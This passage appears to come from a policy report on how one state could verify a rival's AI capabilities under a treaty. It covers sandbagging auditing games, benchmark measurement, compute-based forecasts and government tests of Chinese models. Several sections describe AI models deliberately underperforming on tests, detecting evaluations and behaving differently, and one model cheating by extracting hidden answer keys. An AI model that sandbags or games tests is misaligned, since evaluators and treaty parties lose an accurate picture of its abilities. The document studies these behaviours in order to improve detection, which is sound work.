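UK AISI, with partners at the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran an experiment closer to an inspection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which held back on some tests. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages while reasoning. A second team had to work out which models were holding back and on which tests. It had the models' weights and a small honest model for comparison, but did not know how the first team had trained the models.

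In the first phase, the testers spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations, but could not train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and wrote that only Cedar, which was holding back on most of the tests, was fit for release. Trying many prompts misled them, because unrelated text, even Bible verses, sometimes raised an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's. One of the honest models was the small comparison model, padded to look larger. The testers were 95% sure that it was holding back, because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. B's inspectors could make the same mistake if they arrived convinced that A's model was strong.

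The testers then had 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, so they changed their verdict. They also cleared one honest model. But they ran out of time to train the other sandbagger, Oak, on the hacking challenges it was failing on purpose, and they withdrew their correct verdict on it. They ended with correct verdicts on two of the five models.

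Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the training had probably taught the model something as well as unlocking it. Models that had not been made to underperform also improved after this kind of training, in one case by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so a jump in the score does not prove cheating.

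B might not need that proof if the treaty limits what A's model can do. B would then need to know the highest score the model can reach, and fine-tuning on the test itself came closest to revealing it, whether or not anyone had hidden anything. The treaty would have to specify whether abilities that appear only after fine-tuning count towards the limit. Counting them would be reasonable, because A's cyber service can fine-tune its own model.

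The experiment had one team of testers and only two sandbaggers in the main game, both made from the same original model, so it cannot show how often such methods would work. Its rules also barred the team that made the sandbaggers from training its models against tests of their internals, and A would not have to follow that rule.

### Three causes of one low score

Suppose state B tests state A's model and finds that it exploits 20% of the flaws in the test, below a treaty limit of 50%. The score may understate what the model can do because B chose poor methods, because A trained the model to underperform, or because the model recognised the test and behaved differently. The model may also be no better than its score.

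If weak testing caused a low score, better scaffolds or larger budgets should raise it, and the same changes should help comparable models from other developers. If the model is deliberately underperforming, its score may stay low despite these changes. According to Mahran's analysis, a more discerning tester might expose concealment that a larger budget would not. Fine-tuning can work where prompting fails because it may remove the concealment altogether.

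A low score that comes from A's training is not always a sign of bad faith. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability with a shallow technique may only hide it. A could then sincerely but wrongly declare its model safe.

In the third case, the model itself causes the underperformance. Taylor and colleagues report that frontier models can already detect testing to some extent, and can behave differently when they do. Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed without being told to. Testers can look for this by making a test resemble ordinary use and checking whether the score rises. They can also read the chain of thought, if A provides it. This may reveal the strategy of a model that reasons about it, but may not expose a model that has learned to underperform without such reasoning.

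The cause of the shortfall affects how much B should worry. If A hid the ability, A can presumably use it at will. If the model is underperforming without A causing it, A's engineers may be getting the same poor results as B. Barnett and Thiergart note that assessments of misuse need only consider abilities that people can bring out, but that under-elicitation is much more worrying when the danger is an AI system acting on its own.

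### One model, three figures

Measurements can be unstable even when the developer cooperates. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, a version without the usual safeguards, the unedited chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold. METR used its standard measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

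The model often cheated. In one case it hid code in its draft answers that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark them, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
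|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate for GPT-5.6 is at least 24 times the smallest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating does not settle which estimate is right, because it removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks.

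METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. B would be reluctant to rely on A's own scores in the same way. Under a treaty limit of 50 hours, A could have cited the first figure as evidence that it was complying, and B could have cited the second as evidence that it was not.

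Cheating also complicates the rule that one success proves an ability. A model that finds the answer key has shown some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system, which is the skill that A and B agreed to limit, but it has not shown that it can do the task. Testers therefore have to check how a model reached its answers before counting them as evidence for or against an ability.

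### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt. The chance that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

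*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is why 300 failures give a limit of 1%. Thirty failures give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

The limit covers only the methods that B tried. If B divides 300 attempts equally among five scaffolds and every attempt fails, *n* is 60 for each scaffold and the limit for each is 5%. The results give no limit for a sixth scaffold that B never ran.

The number of tasks matters too. Suppose B picks ten software flaws at random from the class that the treaty covers, and the model fails 30 times on each. When B generalizes to the rest of the class, *n* is the 10 flaws, not the 300 attempts. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%. The model might therefore still be able to exploit about a quarter of the flaws, which is well below the treaty's limit of 50%. Ten flaws chosen at random would be enough to rule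 out chance as a reason to doubt A, and the remaining doubt would be almost entirely about B's methods.

A larger sample would reduce the remaining uncertainty but take a lot of compute. At UK AISI's cap of 50 million tokens per attempt, 300 failed attempts could use 15 billion tokens.

### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer" to allow for abilities that a test misses. A developer would introduce protective measures when a model reached a level somewhat below the one considered dangerous. Similarly, B could treat A's model as over the limit *T* if it scored at least *T* − *d*, where *d* is the margin. A model that scored lower would truly be under the limit as long as the elicitation gap was no larger than *d*.

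The margin *d* is hard to choose. A margin of 30 points would cover the largest scaffold effect that Starace measured. With a limit of 50%, any model scoring 20% or more would then fail. But GPT-4 Turbo would still have passed with its score of 5%, even though a better scaffold raised that score to 71%. To catch it, B would have needed a margin of 45 points, and would then have had to treat any model that exploited one flaw in twenty as a violation.

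A margin based on past models may also be too small for later ones. Starace found no guarantee that the gap shrinks as models improve, and the token experiments suggest it can grow if the test budget stays the same. Davidson and colleagues expected cheap new techniques to keep making existing models more capable, so B would need to repeat its tests even if A never retrained the model.

If A is honest, it would object that the margin forbids models the treaty allows. A could also cheat if it knew the margin, by training its model to score just below the resulting limit. The two sides would also need different margins if one had better access. If American testers can fine-tune a Chinese model while Chinese testers can only query an American one, the Chinese testers need a larger margin to be equally safe.

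McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's score at many computing budgets and comparing models over the same wide range. If the score levels off as the budget grows, B has some reason to use a smaller margin, though only for the scaffold and tools used in those tests. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, B has a reason to withhold judgement. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers remove possible sandbagging by training the model on examples from the test itself, and B could ask to do this before measuring anything.

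MIRI's *Summary* of a report by two of its staff, Scher and Thiergart, judges that as of 2026 AI models' capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. It suggests that testing might catch up if an international agreement slowed frontier model development. States would have to sign that agreement before they had the tests to check compliance.

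## Predicting capability from declared training compute

B can also estimate what A's model can do from the compute used to train it. A would declare how many operations its training run used, and B would compare that number with the compute of models whose scores it already knows. American seismologists similarly estimated the power of Soviet underground nuclear tests from the tremors during the Cold War. The method appeals to B because a model trained to fail tests still needs a full training run. The UN board's scientists also think outsiders can check how much computing power a developer uses.

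### From operations to a predicted score

B first estimates the number of operations used in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, often uses the rule that training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations (FLOP). For each weight and token, two operations go to predicting the token and four to working out how to correct the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. B could instead multiply the hours the chips ran by their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B, the first method gives 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the second 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, even though Meta published most of the figures that both methods need.

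Estimates of training compute are much rougher when the developer doesn't publish figures such as the number of weights. For GLM-4, a model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI offered only through an API in 2024, Epoch AI had to guess the number of weights and allowed for a tenfold error either way. American testers can count the weights of the Chinese models they download, but Chinese analysts cannot do the same for the strongest American models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues note in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that the public no longer knows the training compute of most frontier models.

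B then adjusts for efficiency, since better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Let *F* be the declared compute, *g* the yearly gain and *t* the number of years since some reference model:

*F*<sub>eff</sub> = *F* × *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

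A's model should then match a model that used *F*<sub>eff</sub> operations and the older methods.

To turn effective compute into a forecast, B needs a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to a series of training runs. The usual form predicts loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of text:

loss = *c* + *a* × *F*<sub>eff</sub><sup>−α</sup>

Here *c* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fit gives *a* and α. If α were 0.15, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 29% of the loss above *c*.

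Scaling laws extrapolate well when the developer keeps to one training recipe. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports forecasts of models' average error on a set of language tasks, based on runs with a twentieth of the compute. The forecasts came within 0.05% of the measured error for a model with 6.9 billion weights, and within 3.6% for a smaller model with an unusually long training run.

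The agreement between A and B limits what a model can do, however, and loss is only a proxy for that. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability as long as the data stays the same in pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But B knows neither A's training recipe nor its data. Performance on individual tasks is also less regular than loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

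B could skip the loss and fit a curve from compute straight to benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues used an S-shaped curve, which cannot fall below 0% or exceed 100%:

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*u* ln *F* + *v*)</sup>)

The middle of such a curve is nearly straight. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* finds that on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, most models trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP barely beat guessing, and that above this level scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. It has no compute figures for many of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's o1, so the trend leaves them out.

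Pimpale and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. For frontier models, forecasts from compute had a typical error of about 12 points, compared with 12.5 for forecasts from release date alone. The best method used release date to predict a general ability score, then used that score to predict the benchmark result, with an error of about 8 points. At the frontier, A's declaration would therefore have given B little information beyond the release date. In a separate comparison of all 38 models, forecasts from compute missed by 10 points and those from release date by 15, probably because a recent model can also be a small one.

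### A worked example

Suppose the reference model used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and A declares the same amount for a model it finished a year later. B must then choose a value for *g*, and published estimates differ widely.

A 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, on models from 2012 to 2023, found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 64. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale and assumed that a model's position on it depends on compute like this:

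capability = *k* ln *F* + *q*

In this formula *k* is how much ability extra compute adds, and *q* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three families of Llama models, because the members of each family differ in size but share a training recipe. With *k* fixed, *q* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given level of ability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. This result is fragile because *k* was estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implied a factor of 20, and the full range was 1 to 50. For the models with the most efficient methods at each date, the central estimate was 9.

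MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of ability, and measures how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

Estimates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. In the online discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic blamed models such as xAI's Grok 3, which had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the objection but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*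 gives an overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Estimate | Yearly gain *g* | A's effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper | 3 | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

The highest figure is 20 times the lowest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, a 20-fold increase takes nearly two years (ln 20 / ln 5 ≈ 1.9).

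The corresponding gap in ability is shorter, because algorithms improve while compute grows. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, 20 times the effective compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 20, or about 0.50 units, and the best models have been gaining about 0.55 units a year. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore leaves B unsure of A's position by roughly eleven months, so B could not tell from the declaration whether export controls had put A six months behind.

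The same spread can put B's forecast for A's model on either side of the agreed 50% limit. Suppose the reference model exploits 30% of the flaws in B's test, and scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as they do on GPQA Diamond. A threefold gain then adds about 6 points and a 60-fold gain about 21, so the forecast runs from 36% to 51%. The 12-point forecasting error would widen this range, but it can't simply be added, because part of it already comes from changing efficiency.

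B has some grounds for choosing within the range. The MIRI post measures how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model already has it. This catch-up may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader's methods and train on its outputs. A high *g* is appropriate if A is behind B's companies, and a lower one may be if A is ahead, but B is still trying to find out where A stands. Companies also differ in skill, and Epoch AI's newsletter acknowledges that one of its writer's own estimates wrongly treated all of them as equally efficient at any given time.

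### What a compute figure leaves out

Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. New methods for training models to reason, largely through reinforcement learning, then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. This saving applies to the final training run. The experiments behind the new methods also use a great deal of compute.

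Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the exact amounts are uncertain. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. A foreign analyst who used training compute to rank the two models' capabilities would have put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI attributes the reversal to commercial pressure, which left OpenAI too little time to apply new methods to a larger model. It expected the next generation to use more compute again.

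Even within one model line, the pre-training figure can stay the same while ability jumps. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of its earlier Kimi K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute". Both models have about 3 trillion weights. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave them:

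| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 44 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 13% | 67% |
| Cyber Index | 41% | 64% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

If A and B had set their 50% limit on the Cyber Index, the first model would have complied and the second would have broken the agreement, even though it needed no new pre-training run. B also could not have predicted the gains with a single adjustment for post-training, because scores rose 54 points on one test and 2 on another.

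A treaty could require states to declare post-training compute separately. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a proposal by Scher to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and post-training above 10<sup>23</sup>. A post-training limit would catch large increases like Moonshot's. It has to be low to be useful, since post-training made up only about a tenth of the cheaper run in Epoch AI's illustration.

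The declaration also excludes the compute that A spends each time it uses the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical case of an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it reasons at length and tries many times. One proposed remedy, in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), is to estimate capability from a weighted sum of two logarithms:

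*w*<sub>1</sub> log(training compute) + *w*<sub>2</sub> log(compute at the time of use)

B could apply this to a public product if it could estimate how much compute each answer takes. B would have to guess the second term for A's cyber service, and the guess matters a lot because the hacking scores that McFadyen and colleagues measured were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt.

Distillation also hides compute, because analysts usually count only the smaller model's own training and omit the larger model on which it depends. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. When the larger model belongs to a foreign company, the omitted training took place in another country. If the US agencies are right that Chinese companies have distilled American models, an inspector could visit every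 data centre in China without finding that compute. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of ability with less compute, but not exceed that level with the same compute. B can therefore roughly bound the effect by estimating the ability of the best model that A could have copied.

Better data may explain most of the measured gains in efficiency. Epoch AI cites the shift from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks developers want models to do. This is a problem for an agreement about one skill, because A could declare its compute truthfully while filling its training data with software flaws and working exploits. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence of such specialisation in commercial models. Anthropic's models did better on a programming benchmark than expected from their general ability, and worse on one that uses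 images.

Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same loss at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Those runs were billions of times smaller than A's, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is at the frontier. But they suggest that B could make an error by measuring *g* on small models and applying it to a large one.

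### The dispute over thresholds

Governments have used compute figures despite these gaps. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Both rules relied on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have no independent technical check on them.

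The arguments for compute thresholds are mostly practical. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) presents compute as a proxy for capability and risk that can trigger an audit before a training run begins. The burden is small because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. According to *GATE* (2025), few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for better software. The early timing of the audit would be the most useful feature for B, which cannot test a model that A has yet to train.

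Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari, she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk does not rise steadily with compute, and that thresholds do not account for abilities that emerge from how people use a model. Pistillo and Villalobos then described four ways a developer could build a powerful model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model it already has, or using more compute when the model runs.

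Defenders of compute thresholds have since narrowed their claims. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues still consider thresholds practical but want them combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. Erben and colleagues propose a way to define, measure and update the EU threshold, but leave the compute used to run a model as an open problem. Ansari considers thresholds useful as a first screen but inadequate as a system of control on their own.

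Defenders and critics therefore largely agree on the facts. The harder problem, especially in a treaty, is how often a threshold must change. Suppose a capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to reach today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could reach it with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about two years. If efficiency improves 60-fold a year, that would take less than seven months, and states rarely renegotiate treaties that quickly. Proposals for international agreements also differ on where to start. *How to Catch a GPU* lists proposed outright limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

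### Using A's declaration

B can reasonably use a declaration to estimate a rough range for a model's ability and to decide when to ask for a closer inspection. Setting the compute level that triggers an inspection requires the same choice of *g*. Suppose that, with the reference year's methods, models start to exceed the 50% limit at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A year later, B should inspect any model above 10<sup>27</sup> / *g*, which is 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> at the lowest estimate of *g* and 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the highest. After two years at the highest rate, the trigger would fall to about 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. That is less than the 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> that Epoch AI estimates for Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, so B would have to inspect models that pose no plausible threat. A middle value of *g*, which B revises as it learns the actual rate from new models, would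 miss some dangerous models but keep the number of inspections manageable.

B can also use the forecast to spot suspicious test results. If A's declaration implies a score of around 45% and the model scores 5%, B has a reason to ask for permission to fine-tune it. The shortfall would not prove cheating, though. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, testers wrongly accused an honest model because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

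The prediction depends on the declared figure, which A has a reason to understate. A could leave out post-training, or split a run between several data centres and declare only one. A high figure is easier to believe, since A would gain nothing under the agreement by overstating its compute and inviting an inspection. How far B can trust a low figure depends on whether B can check how many chips A has and how they were used during the months in question.

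## How governments have tested rivals' publicly released models

If A publishes a model, B does not have to rely on A's declaration. The United States and Britain have run a series of government tests on models published by Chinese companies since September 2025. These tests are the closest real examples of B measuring A's models, although they did not check compliance with a treaty limit. The testers mostly wanted to know how far the Chinese models trailed American ones. CAISI has done most of the testing because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to test leading Chinese models and publish the results.

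### The first two assessments

In its first assessment, on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The two sides scored about the same on questions about science and general knowledge, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

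Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and CAISI (2025) tested it within weeks. These are some of the results, in percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
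| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest mathematics score of any model in the comparison, but it trailed GPT-5 by more than 30 points on Cybench. CAISI called it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That description fits Cybench, where the two tied, better than CVE-Bench, where Kimi K2 Thinking scored 14 points higher. The gaps between models vary by benchmark, so no single figure shows how far one model lags another.

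### From scores to a lag in months

CAISI's 2026 assessments put every model on one scale. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, by running the weights itself and reproducing one of the developer's scores as a check. It later did the same with GLM-5.2. The DeepSeek score was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that need no tools, so the check would not detect a scaffold that handicaps the model on long hacking tasks.

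For those longer tasks, CAISI gives all models the same simple scaffold and the same budget, which it counts in weighted tokens. CAISI published the weights in its report on GLM-5.2:

*W* = *O* + 0.23*U* + 0.02*I*

*O* is the number of tokens the model writes, *U* the number of different input tokens it reads, and *I* the total it reads, including repeats. The discount for repeats matters because a model working through a long task rereads the whole record at every step. If it writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million different ones and reads 20 million in all, its weighted total is 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000, just under the one-million limit CAISI set for its hacking challenges.

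To combine the scores, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. Model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p*<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

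A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), are e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When two models attempt the same task the difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities:

odds<sub>1</sub> / odds<sub>2</sub> = e<sup>θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub></sup>

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subjects. It then converted the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800.

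GPT-5.5 was therefore 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10<sup>460/400</sup>). GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves once in ten attempts. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the errors are independent, the true odds ratio lies between about 11 and 18.

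The ratio describes single tasks and will not match the overall scores. On CAISI's hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of only about 5 to 1. Tasks that are very easy or very hard for both models add equally to both scores and bring the totals closer together.

CAISI converts points into months by finding when American models reached the same rating. V4 Pro's 800 points put it close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI reported a lag of about eight months. This lag depends very little on what American companies have done since. If GPT-5.5 had scored 1,500, V4 Pro would still have lagged by about eight months, but the odds ratio between the two models would have been 56 to 1. A government judging export controls may want the lag in months, but one preparing for cyber attacks also needs to know the size of the difference.

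### Why DeepSeek's own figures looked better

DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Nearly all of CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek comes from three of its nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4 Pro (%) | V4 Pro's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94 | 96 | +2 |
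| FrontierScience | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46 | 32 | −14 |
| PortBench (programming) | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 63 | 46 | −17 |

V4 Pro averaged about a point ahead on the first six benchmarks and 16 points behind on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. A developer chooses which results to publish, but CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any scores, so it could not have based its choice on V4 Pro's low scores.

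Contamination may explain some of the difference. CAISI built PortBench and has never published its tasks, and only a few outsiders have received the ARC-AGI-2 questions, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained on either. PortBench and the public programming benchmark test related skills, yet V4 Pro trailed by 16 points on PortBench and 5 on the public one. But V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which come from a public training site.

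The tests also differ in how well they separate strong models. Two models that both score above 90% in mathematics will have similar scores there even if their abilities differ widely. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a whole program in another language, and the hacking challenges also take many steps. V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks than at answering questions. CAISI's results cannot distinguish this explanation from contamination. Either way, B's estimate would have been off by six months if it had accepted A's selection of tests.

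### GLM-5.2 and the British estimate

Z.ai similarly claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. On PortBench, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. A separate calculation for hacking alone put it level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had published no hacking results, so CAISI's were new information, unlike its mathematics scores.

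Small testing choices can erase or create a gap this size. The prompt that made a 5–10% difference to GLM-5.2's mathematics scores is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. With it, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME and tied with the American models. A score 5–10% lower would have put it behind all of them.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a similar figure for hacking. The institute tested open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks of its own, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty, from tasks for a technically minded beginner to those for an expert with ten years' experience. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

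UK AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) with about 20 machines. The planned attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released seven months earlier. Combining the results, UK AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

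In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark says he thinks the larger gap on the cyber range shows that open-weight models generalise less well than their test scores suggest. Clark has a commercial interest in this reading because he co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI treated the range as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

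The narrowing lag does not mean that Chinese developers had caught up with the latest advances. In April 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched a model from before those jumps. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would make similar jumps.

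### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so they could not have used the public download. They did not explain how they accessed the model, saying only that the details of its "hosting setup" had limited them to selected cyber tests. They probably queried a copy on someone else's computers, most likely Moonshot's, although Moonshot could have arranged private access. If they used Moonshot's service, they had the usual disadvantages of black-box testing, and Moonshot could have watched the tests.

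| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models (average) |
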